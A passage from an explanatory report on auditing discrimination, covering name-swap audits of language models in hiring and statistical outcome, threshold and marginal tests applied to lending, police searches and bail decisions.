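| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

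None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white-coded names. Seven clearly favoured Black-coded names, two favoured them by a margin that is not significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and four showed no detectable gap. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with complete results favoured women.

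Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training developers use to shape a model's behaviour first overcorrected an old bias and then moved towards neutrality. They may be right, but they tested only one model from 2023, and the newest model in the table has one of the larger reversals.

They add that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was bigger than the employers' gap, which they give as 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues report 2.1 points as their main result for employers, which is the same as the model's gap.

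Names can affect decisions even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers within 2,803 pairs of twin applications, favoring each group almost equally often. It accepted so few candidates that over two-fifths of those it accepted had a twin it rejected. An applicant rejected in this way has grounds for complaint even if the model didn't disadvantage her group overall.

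Some of those splits may have had nothing to do with names, because models can give different answers to identical prompts. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated the answers as fixed, but that setting doesn't guarantee identical answers in practice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite earlier work in which one clinical system, at its default settings, changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical prompts. This noise adds about equally to b and c, so it doesn't create a gap between them. But to learn how often the name itself mattered, an auditor has to run some applications twice under the same name and compare the results.

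Comparing differences between names with random variation is easy to get wrong. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) scored the same profiles under names from six groups, three racial groups for each sex. In a draft, they divided the spread between the highest and lowest group by the difference between two identical runs, got about 2.4, and interpreted this as substantial bias. But with bell-shaped noise, the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times as wide as the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six groups with two runs. After they corrected the error, a small effect remained in some of the hiring tests, with white men's names scoring lowest.

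### Format, order and recognition

Audits of language models have often contradicted one another. Of the eight earlier audits listed in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two found a mixture. Lukk suspected that the form of the question caused the disagreement, and gave 14 models requests for financial help in several formats. The models favoured minority names when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked requests side by side. When they divided $10,000 among requests that differed only in the name, they mostly split it equally, and the average racial disparity was $36. The disparity was $121 when the requests also told different stories, which disguised the test.

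Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles in each field from Morla and colleagues and paired each with 40 names. Five current models rated the applications, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked them in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. One or two would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of comparisons, and no difference remained significant.

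How much this rules out depends on the question. In hiring, the share of yes decisions differed by 0.2 points between Black and white names, and the interval excluded an average gap of even one point across the five models. Black names were rated slightly higher, by about half as much as Lukk had found. For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could exclude a penalty as large as Lukk's only in hiring. They also allowed ties, so part of Lukk's reversal may come from forcing models to rank equal applications.

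Vohra and Ravikiran's findings conflict less with those of Gao and colleagues than they seem to. Several of the gaps in the earlier study were around half a point, close to the smallest that Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, was tested in both studies. It favoured Black-coded names by 1.04 points in the first, and its ratings also favoured them in the second, but by an amount that could be chance. The small number of profiles in the second study may also matter, because a name can change only a decision that is already close, and 12 profiles may include few such decisions. Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 job postings.

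A candidate's place in the list had the largest effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 of a rank, about twice the largest effect of race or sex on the same scale, although the data aren't enough to establish that the effect of order is really larger. Auditors can cancel out order effects by showing each candidate in every position equally often. But if an employer lists applicants alphabetically and one group's surnames tend to come earlier in the alphabet, the order effect creates a gap between groups.

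Models also recognise some tests. The five models always gave the same rank to four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. When asked afterwards to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those sets fairness tests just as often, so these results don't show that the models were hiding a preference. Otherwise identical applications make the test obvious when shown side by side, whichever detail varies, and a tie between them doesn't show how a model would treat applicants who really differ.

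Varying the quality of the four applications helped disguise the test, and the models then described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time. With a single application, they practically never did. The wording of the question also mattered, as the figure for the disguised sets rose to 70% when "a test of fairness" was one of several options offered. These results favour showing one candidate at a time, as Gao and colleagues did, for much the same reason that Kline and colleagues left days between their pairs.

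When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on the five-point scale. They then found that a scheduling error in their own study had put those names on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points. A name test works only if names are assigned independently of qualifications.

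### What else a name carries

A name can suggest social class as well as race, so an employer who avoids certain names might be reacting to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by using birth records to find the average education of mothers who chose each name. They found little relationship between the mothers' education and callbacks. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. They found no clear evidence that an applicant's particular first name mattered within a group, which suggests that employers were responding mainly to race and sex.

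The question is more open for models. When Morla and colleagues asked models what the names suggested, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social class they associated with the names varied with race. The researchers therefore treat any gap as a response to everything a name conveys. This weakens the claim that race is the cause, but a gap disadvantages the applicant whatever its cause.

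A name is only one way to learn someone's race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, signalling the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. When the cue was a name, Black and white users received nearly the same answers on average. Dialect and explicit labels more often produced differences, and which group GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured depended on the cue. A model that passes a name test could therefore still score a cover letter lower because of its dialect. The 2024 mortgage experiment and the 2026 name tests also differ in how they signalled race, as well as in the age of the models.

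In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 résumés for each of six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills identical. Besides the name, the versions differed in title, pronouns and descriptive words, so a woman might be described as "understanding" and a man as "technical". Five mostly older models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average salaries in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race varied from model to model.

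The researchers then tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns, using 300 résumés and four of the models. Describing a candidate in typically male words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations. Changing only the name, title and pronouns to male ones clearly raised it in four of them. So some of the original gap was a response to wording that an employer could regard as relevant, and an auditor would have been wrong to attribute the whole gap to a woman's name.

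The results for GPT-4o-mini show how much an audit's verdict can depend on these choices. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the model answered yes for women 1.85 percentage points more often than for men. When Keita and colleagues had it act as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated salaries $899 higher for men on average. With the descriptive words held fixed, a man's name lowered its estimate by $329, a difference that could be due to chance. An employer that uses a model both to screen applicants and to suggest their pay needs to test each use separately.

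### A prompt is not a vacancy

Both kinds of test use applications of equal quality, at least on average, but people and models judge them in different situations. An employer has a limited number of jobs, other applicants to consider and interviews to pay for. The models in the test by Gao and colleagues were given one candidate at a time, with no limit on how many they could accept. Their share of yes answers ranged from 13% to 91%, and a tool that accepts 91% of candidates does little screening. The contact rate among the employers in 2022 was about 24%.

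The same gap in percentage points can mean different things at different acceptance rates. GPT-3.5-turbo and the 2022 employers both favoured white names by about 2.1 points. For the employers, a Black name lowered the odds of a yes by roughly 12%. For the model, which accepted nearly everyone, it lowered the odds by about 23%, and the model rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often than white-coded ones. If the employer had told the model to accept only a quarter of candidates, the gap might have been larger or smaller, but the experiment does not show which. A fairer comparison would give the model the employers' contact rate as a target and let it choose from a realistic pool.

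The two tests also measure different outcomes. A callback is an employer's action, while a missing callback may mean that nobody opened the application. A model has to answer with one of two words, and an employer may then ignore that answer. Neither a callback nor a model's answer is a job offer, so both tests miss discrimination in interviews and pay negotiations.

The 2.1-point average combines many firms, some of which discriminate far more than others, whereas employers that use similar models may share the same biases, which a name test on one model can't detect. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between two candidates, with each candidate listed first half the time. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% for the raw versions to 17.3% for the versions that had gone through further training.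 Much of the agreement probably reflected shared views of skills and qualifications, but the further-trained versions were also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and their rate of consistent rejection ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age.

Even if the conditions matched perfectly, the test could not show who performs well. It can establish disparate treatment, but not whether a requirement that applies to everyone, such as a degree, is necessary for the job, so an employer could pass while using a practice with a large disparate impact. It also doesn't separate animus from statistical discrimination, though Kline and colleagues note that US employment law generally prohibits both, so an auditor looking for a violation may not need to tell them apart. If an employer defends the gap as a sound prediction of performance, the test can't check that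 claim, because invented applicants have no job performance to measure.

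## What do repayment and job performance reveal about the standard applied?

Gary Becker, who modelled taste-based discrimination, proposed looking for a double standard in how well real employees do their jobs and whether real borrowers repay. If a lender is prejudiced against group 2, it holds applicants from that group to a higher standard, so those it approves should repay more often than approved applicants from group 1. An outcome test compares success rates across groups among those selected, and treats a higher rate as a sign that the group faced a tougher standard.

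Comparing approval rates, which researchers call a benchmark test, can mislead because the underwriter's private information may explain the gap. Becker's comparison avoids that problem because she should have stopped lending to both groups at the same level of risk, whatever she learned. Researchers have applied the idea to lending, hiring, academic publishing, police searches and elections. In 2011 the political scientists Sarah Anzia and Christopher Berry asked why congresswomen outperform congressmen. We would expect this difference if voters hold women to a tougher standard.

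### Why averages mislead

*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination. A lender approves every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying, regardless of group. Approved applicants from one group repay 71% of the time and those from the other 64%, because the two groups have different mixes of safe and risky applicants. An auditor using the outcome test would conclude that the lender had held the group with the 71% rate to a higher standard.

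It is a mistake to judge an underwriter's cutoff by the average repayment rate of the people she approves. Suppose every applicant has a 90%, 60% or 30% chance of repaying, and the underwriter knows each applicant's chance and approves anyone above 50%. Group 1 has 300 applicants with a 90% chance and 100 with a 60% chance, while group 2 has 100 with a 90% chance and 300 with a 60% chance. Approved applicants then repay 82.5% of the time in group 1 and 67.5% in group 2, even though the riskiest people she approved had a 60% chance in both groups.

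Economists call this problem inframarginality. Average outcomes among the selected can differ across groups even when everyone faces the same cutoff. Averages can also hide a double standard. If group 2 has few very safe applicants, those approved may repay less often than group 1's even though they faced a tougher cutoff. Sufficiency has the same problem because it requires equal repayment rates among the approved, which are the rates the outcome test compares, so a lender can fail sufficiency while applying one cutoff to everyone.

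In 2001 the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd argued that, in police searches, the average driver might be as likely to carry drugs as the borderline one. If officers find drugs more often on one group of drivers, they search that group more, and those drivers carry less, until searches of every group succeed equally often. According to Gaebler and Goel, critics have found this assumption at odds with the evidence. It is even harder to imagine loan applicants adjusting their chances of repaying in this way.

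### Estimating the cutoffs

In *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) tried to estimate the cutoffs directly. They developed their threshold test on traffic stops, where an officer decides whether to search a driver and the outcome is whether the search finds contraband, such as drugs or weapons. A search is a burden, so discrimination here means a lower cutoff.

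The test uses four facts about each stop: the driver's race, the police department, whether the officer searched, and whether she found anything. It treats a stop as a sequence of three steps:

1. The officer sizes up the driver and arrives at a probability, p, that he is carrying contraband.
2. She searches if p reaches the cutoff that her department applies to drivers of his race.
3. If she searches, she finds contraband with probability p.

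The value of p varies from driver to driver. Simoiu and colleagues assume that within each race and department it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves running from 0 to 1. Two numbers determine the curve's shape, one for the average and one for how tightly the values cluster. The search rate is the share of drivers whose p is above the cutoff, and the success rate is the average p among those drivers.

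There are three unknowns for each race in each department, including the cutoff, but the records supply only two rates. Quite different cutoffs can therefore fit the same records. In one example, officers search 71% of group 1's drivers and 64% of group 2's, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Cutoffs of 30% for group 1 and 35% for group 2 would produce these figures. So would cutoffs of 30% and 25%, if officers could more easily tell guilty from innocent drivers in group 2. The police discriminate against group 1 in the first case and against group 2 in the second.

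There were too few observed rates to estimate every unknown separately, so the researchers built each distribution from a race effect shared by all departments and a department effect shared by all races. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this cuts the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. They also assumed that the cutoffs for drivers of one race cluster around a common value across departments, which makes the estimates more stable where officers stopped few drivers of that race.

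The researchers ran the test on 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments. They estimated the average cutoff at 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. An auditor using the outcome test would conclude that Raleigh's police discriminated against white drivers. The threshold test pointed to discrimination against Black drivers instead, with an estimated cutoff of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers.

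Simoiu and colleagues attribute the reversal to a group of Black drivers whose risk was obviously high. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeeded 52% of the time across the state. These easy cases would raise the average success rate without changing the cutoff.

The gap between cutoffs for white drivers and those for Black and Hispanic drivers persisted when the researchers split the data by year, time of day, age or sex. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the cutoffs barely differed, as expected. But the data don't record which offence an officer suspected. If officers more often suspected serious crimes when they stopped Black drivers, they might have had a legitimate reason to search on weaker evidence.

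Gaebler and Goel also raise a more basic objection to the threshold test, which Goel helped design. The data alone don't determine the test's estimates, which are sensitive to the assumed shape of the curves. A bank could use the test with branches in place of police departments, but it would have to assume that the groups' risks differ in the same way at every branch.

### Combining approval and repayment rates

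The robust outcome test, which Gaebler and Goel propose instead, doesn't estimate cutoffs. It only identifies which group faced the higher one. In lending, an auditor concludes that a group faced a tougher standard if two things are true:

- The lender approved a smaller share of that group's applicants.
- Those it approved repaid more often.

If the two comparisons support different conclusions, the test is inconclusive. In the example with a single 50% cutoff, the group that repaid at 71% also got loans more often, so the auditor would correctly make no accusation.

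If a lender applies a single cutoff, a safer group should get more loans and also repay more of them. If the safer group gets fewer loans, or the riskier group repays more often, the lender must have set that group a higher cutoff. So when one group has both fewer approvals and better repayment, the auditor can conclude that it faced the higher cutoff without knowing which group is safer.

This argument depends on a condition about how risk is distributed. Let R be an applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the underwriter knows. Then

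P(A = 1 | R = r) must only rise, or only fall, as r increases.

Group 1's share of applicants must either keep rising or keep falling from the riskiest applicants to the safest. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It tends to hold when good and bad risks are about equally hard to tell apart in both groups.

The test can go wrong when one group's risks are more widely spread than the other's. In *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel construct a lender that applies a 50% cutoff to everyone. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and the approved applicants repay at rates of 62% and 67%, respectively. The second group has more applicants who are very unlikely to repay, which lowers its approval rate, and more who are very likely to repay, which raises its repayment rate. The auditor would therefore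 find a double standard that doesn't exist. Something similar could happen at a real bank if one group's applicants had long credit histories and the other's had short ones.

Gaebler and Goel checked whether the condition is realistic by estimating risks for four sets of people: applicants to an online lending platform, defendants with COMPAS scores, pedestrians stopped by New York police, and law school students. The condition held approximately in all four. They then simulated decision-makers with many combinations of cutoffs for the two groups. When the robust test was conclusive, it was nearly always right, whereas the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-maker had favoured. For lending, though, the risk estimates came from a model trained on people who had received loans, and applicants without loans may differ in ways the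 model missed.

A large gap in base rates makes the test inconclusive more often. Suppose group 2 is much riskier than group 1 and the lender is also moderately tougher on it. Group 2 will get fewer loans, but its approved borrowers may still repay less often than group 1's, so the test is inconclusive even though the lender is discriminating. In the simulations, this happened most with the law school data, where the groups' bar exam pass rates differed most.

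In North Carolina, the two comparisons between Black and white drivers disagreed in 42 of the 100 departments, including Raleigh, so the robust test would have been inconclusive there. The threshold test found lower cutoffs for Black drivers in nearly every department. An auditor who relies on its results where the robust test is inconclusive has to accept its extra assumptions about the shape of the curves.

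Gaebler and Goel applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. For searches the rule is reversed, so the test indicates discrimination against a group if officers search its members more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider that result implausible because it conflicts with much earlier work. Agreement with earlier work supports the robust test less strongly than the simulations do, because the true cutoffs were known in the simulations. They also could not check their condition on the California data, because officers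 recorded many details only when they made a search.

The robust test requires little data, since an auditor can calculate both rates from totals that many institutions already keep. But both gaps must be larger than chance would explain, so the test cannot be used on most individual underwriters. The outcome must also be recorded fairly. If managers underrate people hired from group 2, the auditor may miss the tougher standard those people faced in hiring.

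### Finding the borderline cases

The marginal outcome test compares success rates among the people in each group whom the decision-maker was only just willing to select. Records don't identify these people, but an auditor can find them by comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. Suppose the earlier applicants, who have a 90%, 60% or 30% chance of repaying, are randomly assigned in equivalent sets to two underwriters. The strict underwriter requires a 75% chance of repayment and the lenient one 50%, so only the lenient one approves the applicants with a 60% chance.

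| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict underwriter's approvals | 300 | 100 |
| Repayments on those loans | 270 | 90 |
| Lenient underwriter's approvals | 400 | 400 |
| Repayments on those loans | 330 | 270 |
| Lenient underwriter's repayment rate | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Extra approvals by the lenient underwriter | 100 | 300 |
| Extra repayments | 60 | 180 |
| Repayment rate on the extra loans | 60% | 60% |

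The averages differ by 15 points, but the borderline rates are equal. The auditor never has to identify a borderline applicant, because she needs only the totals:

borderline repayment rate = extra repayments / extra approvals

The calculation depends on the conditions for leniency designs, including monotonicity, and is more precise when the two underwriters are closer in leniency. If group 1's extra borrowers had chances of repaying just under 75% and group 2's had chances just over 50%, their repayment rates would differ even though each underwriter used one cutoff for both groups. This is the inframarginality problem on a smaller scale. A large pool of decision-makers, each slightly more lenient than the last, reduces the problem, and Will Dobbie and colleagues used such differences in leniency in a 2021 study of loan examiners. Alternatively, one underwriter could approve slightly more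 applicants in a randomly chosen set of cases, which avoids comparing different people's judgement.

### What borderline outcomes can prove

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) argue in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that even if an auditor knew the borderline outcomes perfectly, whether they could infer bias from them would depend on what else the decision-maker cares about.

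Take applicants whose recorded features are identical, and let U again stand for what the underwriter learned privately. In the most general version of their model, she approves an applicant if

P(Y = 1 | A, U) ≥ τ(A, U)

The left side is the applicant's chance of repaying, and the right side is the cutoff, τ, which absorbs every other influence on the decision: prejudice, costs besides default that she associates with a loan, and errors in her predictions. Under one of their definitions, she is unbiased if τ doesn't depend on A, so that applicants who differ only in group face the same cutoff.

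Suppose she asks in interviews about late rent payments, which the file doesn't record. An applicant with no late payments has a 90% chance of repaying if he is from group 1 and an 84% chance if he is from group 2, and each late payment lowers that chance by 2 points. Her cutoff for both groups starts at 60% and rises by 1 point with each late payment, because she dislikes chasing late payers. Group 1's borderline applicants have ten late payments, where the chance of repaying and the cutoff are both 70%. Group 2's have eight, where both are 68%.

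Any two applicants with the same number of late payments faced the same cutoff. But an auditor who saw borderline repayment rates of 70% for group 1 and 68% for the other group would conclude that group 1 faced a tougher standard. Canay and colleagues prove that in this general model the gap between borderline rates can be positive, negative or zero whether or not the decision-maker is biased, and whichever group she is biased against. The test can fail even when late payments are equally common in both groups.

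They rescue the test by restricting the model. If the cutoff can vary with the applicant's group and with features in the auditor's data, but not with anything else about the applicant, then the borderline gap equals the difference between the two cutoffs:

borderline rate in group 1 − borderline rate in group 2 = τ(1) − τ(2)

The auditor then learns the direction and size of the double standard. A bail judge is unlikely to fit this restricted model if she considers a defendant's job or children as well as his risk. Canay and colleagues think loan officers are more likely to fit it, because they have a well-measured goal, incentives to pursue it, and detailed data on earlier borrowers. Even then, the test can't show whether the gap comes from prejudice, mistaken beliefs about a group, or a real difference in costs.

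Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replies that the test needs no such restriction if bias is defined differently. He starts with the decision-maker's mandate, for example to lend to people who will repay. He then asks whether her choices are consistent with accurate statistical discrimination, which means that she correctly predicts that outcome from some set of information, possibly including group membership, and applies the same cutoff to everyone. He counts any departure from this as bias.

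The borderline test can detect such a departure. If an underwriter approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 70%, and her predictions are accurate, then 70% of the people exactly at her cutoff will repay, whatever their group. If repayment rates at the cutoff differ between groups, accurate statistical discrimination can't explain the difference, whatever information she had.

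The underwriter who dislikes chasing late payers approves applicants with up to ten late payments from group 1 and up to eight from group 2. A second underwriter, who considers only repayment but requires a 70% chance of it from group 1 and 68% from group 2, would make exactly the same decisions, so no record of decisions and repayments could distinguish the two. Both are biased by Hull's definition, but only the second is biased by Canay and colleagues'.

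The disagreement is largely about the decision-maker's aims. Canay and colleagues allow her to have aims beyond the measured outcome, and conclude that an auditor must specify them before inferring bias. Hull judges the decision-maker against her mandate, so he treats pursuing another aim as a departure from it. He concedes that his categories describe her behavior and not her intentions. In a later revision of their paper, Canay and colleagues object that the restricted model can describe someone's choices without being true.

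Hull objects that their definition depends on what information the auditor attributes to the decision-maker. A judge might miss part of what a defendant reveals in an interview, but predict accurately from the rest and apply one cutoff. If U includes what she missed, her cutoff appears to vary with U and the restricted model no longer fits her, although she passes under Hull's definition. Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, a study of disability insurance awards, also stress that a researcher has to specify the decision-maker's objective and information.

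The dispute is another reason for a bank to state before an audit which aims its underwriters may legitimately pursue. If only repayment may count, a repayment gap among borderline borrowers shows that someone departed from the policy. If the cost of collecting late payments may also count, the bank has to record late payments for the auditor.

Hull adds a check on whether the decision-maker ranks people accurately. An underwriter who lends to the safest applicants first will take on riskier ones as she approves more, so the repayment rate among her borderline borrowers should fall steadily. If it doesn't, she is misjudging risk or pursuing some other goal, even if that rate is the same across groups.

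A decision-maker can pass the marginal outcome test and still be unfair by other standards. Hull notes that accurate statistical discrimination passes, although it may be illegal. A lender that considered only postcodes could also pass if it predicted repayment accurately from them, while refusing reliable borrowers in poor areas. Hull also cites a study of Texas traffic stops by Benjamin Feigenberg and Conrad Miller. Troopers passed the test but searched minority drivers more often, apparently because they chose drivers almost at random within each group. When searches are random, a borderline driver is the same as an average one, so the success rate doesn't depend on how often the police search each group.

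The test can also conflict with separation. Separation generally requires different cutoffs, which produce a borderline gap, so it is usually impossible to satisfy both.

### Reading a model's score and cutoff

A credit model gives each applicant a score and approves those who reach a cutoff. An auditor with access to the model can look up the cutoff, see how scores are distributed in each group, and list the applicants who barely passed. If the bank has set different cutoffs for the two groups, she can find this disparate treatment without collecting any repayment records.

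Most of the work in the preceding tests is then unnecessary. The auditor can estimate a cutoff without assuming beta distributions, and can learn which group's cutoff is higher without assuming anything about how risks are spread. She doesn't need a lenient model and a strict one to find the borderline cases, so random assignment and monotonicity no longer matter. She also doesn't have to guess whether an unrecorded dislike of late payers moved the cutoff, because any such adjustment would appear in the decision rule.

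She still has to find out whether a score means the same thing in both groups. Hull shows that, for a model, the marginal outcome test becomes a test of calibration at the cutoff, which checks whether people with the same borderline score succeed at the same rate in each group. Suppose the cutoff is a predicted repayment chance of 70%, and that among applicants who score exactly 70%, 70% of group 1 and 78% of group 2 repay. The written cutoff is the same for both groups, but group 2's applicants have to be more likely to repay to reach it.

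Gaebler and Goel count this as a double standard even if nobody intended one. It can arise when the link between an applicant's features and repayment differs by group and the model ignores the difference. For instance, a short credit history might indicate risk in group 1 but only recent immigration in group 2. The model would then underestimate how likely group 2's applicants are to repay, and an auditor who checked only that everyone faced the same cutoff would miss the double standard.

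Few applicants score exactly at the cutoff, so the auditor has to include people slightly above it. If group 1's scores bunch near the bottom of that range and group 2's near the top, the problem of inframarginality returns. But the auditor can see the scores and compare people with the same score, which she cannot do with an underwriter's private estimates.

A gap between groups' borderline outcomes isn't always a sign that a model is biased either. Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) study decision-makers who commit to a rule in advance, knowing that people will respond by changing the characteristic that matters. The best rule then produces different borderline outcomes across groups even if the decision-maker has no discriminatory motive. This could apply to a bank that publishes its scoring rules, if applicants change how they manage their money in response. It applies less to features that applicants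 can't change.

A language model that answers yes or no to an application is harder to audit this way. It may have no written cutoff, and if the auditor asks it for a repayment probability, that number may not determine its answer. To learn what standard the answers imply, she needs repayment records, just as she would for an underwriter.

For a scoring model, the auditor can also list every applicant who scored just below the cutoff. If the bank refused them all, she has their scores but no repayment records to compare with those scores.

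## How can an audit account for applicants who were turned down?

A lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, an employer doesn't learn how a rejected candidate would have performed, and a court doesn't learn whether a defendant it detained would have come back for trial. Researchers call such records selective labels because the outcome, or label, exists only for people the decision-maker selected.

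The lender from the first example approved 480 of the 600 people in group 1 who would have repaid, so its t, the share of would-be repayers it approves, was 80%. But its files on the group contain only 480 repaid loans, 80 defaults and 440 refusals. From these, an auditor can tell only that t is between 52%, if all 440 people refused would have repaid (480 out of 920), and 100%, if none would have. For group 2, t could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. These ranges are too wide for the auditor to test separation.

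She can't solve the problem by looking only at approved applicants. Everyone in that sample was approved, so the lender appears to have approved 100% of the repayers in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap between groups on this criterion is always zero among accepted applicants, however unfair the decisions were.

### The missing numbers

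The auditor doesn't have to know which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Group 1's t is the share of the group that got a loan and repaid it, divided by the group's base rate:

t = 48% / 60% = 80%

The 48% is in the lender's files, so the base rate is the only missing number for each group.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses this fact to audit judges in New York City. Its data cover 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, in which 268 judges decided whether to release a defendant before trial. A companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), applies the same measure to an algorithm's recommendations in the same cases.

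The outcome is misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. A defendant has misconduct potential if he would do either when released. Let t be the release rate among defendants without misconduct potential and e the release rate among those with it. The measure is a weighted sum of the two gaps between white (w) and Black (b) defendants:

Δ = (t_w − t_b) × (1 − m̄) + (e_w − e_b) × m̄

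Here m̄ is the share of all defendants who have misconduct potential. Δ is therefore the average gap in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. It is zero when separation holds, but it can also be zero if two opposite gaps cancel.

To calculate Δ for the judges, an auditor needs each group's average misconduct potential, m. The algorithm requires one more number per group, because the judges decided which defendants have a recorded outcome and the algorithm would have released a different set. This number, s, is the share of the group whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. Statisticians call it a second moment. If r is the share of the group that the algorithm would release, then

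e = s / m

t = (r − s) / (1 − m)

The auditor can find r by running the algorithm on every file. That leaves four quantities to estimate, m and s for each race. The calculation doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it would apply equally well to a language model's recommendations.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

New York's courts assign judges to shifts in rotation, so judges working the same kind of shift in the same courtroom see comparable defendants. If one of them released every defendant, the misconduct rate among her defendants would equal m. No judge does this, but some come fairly close, and an auditor can estimate the misconduct rate at 100% release from how misconduct rates vary with release rates across judges.

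Suppose judges who release 70% of white defendants see misconduct from 26% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 32%. The misconduct rate rises because the more lenient judges also release riskier people. A straight line through the two points reaches 35% at a release rate of 100%, so the estimate of m is 35%.

Arnold and colleagues did this with all 268 judges, separately for each race. Using their preferred curve, which gives the most weight to judges whose release rates are close to 100%, they estimated average misconduct potential at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. The misconduct rates among released defendants were 26.6% and 33.2%, so an auditor who applied those figures to everyone would have underestimated both averages. The same procedure gave an s of 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants.

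The method doesn't require monotonicity, so the judges may disagree about who is risky, but it does assume that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. To check this assumption, the researchers replaced actual misconduct with a prediction they could calculate from every defendant's record, including the records of those detained. Extrapolating from the released defendants came close to the true averages of this prediction, although the 95% interval narrowly missed the true average for white defendants. The check can't cover anything the judges learned at the hearing that isn't in the record.

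### Judges and an algorithm on one scale

The researchers built their own algorithm, modelled on an earlier one for New York. It combines many small decision trees and uses 38 facts about a defendant's criminal history, charges and characteristics such as age, but not race. The researchers trained it on released defendants and set its cutoff so that it would release 73% of all defendants, the same share as the judges released.

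They report that the algorithm would release white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Together with the 73% average and each group's share of the cases, this implies release rates of about 78.4% and 68.0%. The rest is arithmetic:

- e for white defendants = 0.226 / 0.346 ≈ 65%
- e for Black defendants = 0.213 / 0.436 ≈ 49%
- t for white defendants = (0.784 − 0.226) / 0.654 ≈ 85%
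- t for Black defendants = (0.680 − 0.213) / 0.564 ≈ 83%

About 39.3% of all defendants have misconduct potential, so

Δ ≈ 0.025 × 0.607 + 0.165 × 0.393 ≈ 0.080

Arnold and colleagues report 7.9 points, and the difference is due to rounding. The judges' release rates below come from counts in the online appendix to the study of judges.

| | Judges | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants without misconduct potential, released | 86% | about 85% |
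| Black defendants without misconduct potential, released | 83% | about 83% |
| White defendants with misconduct potential, released | 59% | about 65% |
| Black defendants with misconduct potential, released | 52% | about 49% |
| Raw gap in release rates | 6.8 points | 10.4 points |
| Gap at equal misconduct potential (Δ) | 4.2 points | 7.9 points |

Differences in misconduct potential explain about a third of the judges' raw gap and a quarter of the algorithm's. The remaining gap is nearly twice as large for the algorithm as for the judges, even though the algorithm was not given anyone's race. By these estimates, the judges and the algorithm treat defendants who would behave well almost identically. The algorithm's gap is larger because it would mistakenly release more of the risky white defendants than the judges did and fewer of the risky Black defendants.

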